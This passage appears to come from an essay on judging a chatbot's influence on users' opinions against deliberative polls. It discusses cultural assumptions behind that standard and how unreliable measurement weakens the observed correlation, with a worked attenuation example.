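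Relying on trust also raises the question of whose trust counts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about politics can still accept deliberative polls as fair, but they didn't survey anyone to check. They acknowledge that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share its idea of desirable influence.

One part of the problem is easier to test, which is whether a poll would give the same result twice. Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that another random sample would not have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. Random error in either set of shifts also weakens the link between chats and polls:

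observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the poll's shifts × reliability of the chats' shifts).

If the reliabilities were 0.64 for the poll and 0.49 for the chatbot, a chatbot whose true influence matched the poll's exactly would show a correlation of only 0.56. The company could estimate the poll's reliability by holding two polls on the same proposals, with separate samples and briefings written by separate teams. If the two sets of shifts agreed closely, chance differences in sampling and one team's writing habits could not explain much of the result. Both teams might still share a blind spot, so the company could add some factual questions with known answers to both polls and check whether participants' answers became more accurate.
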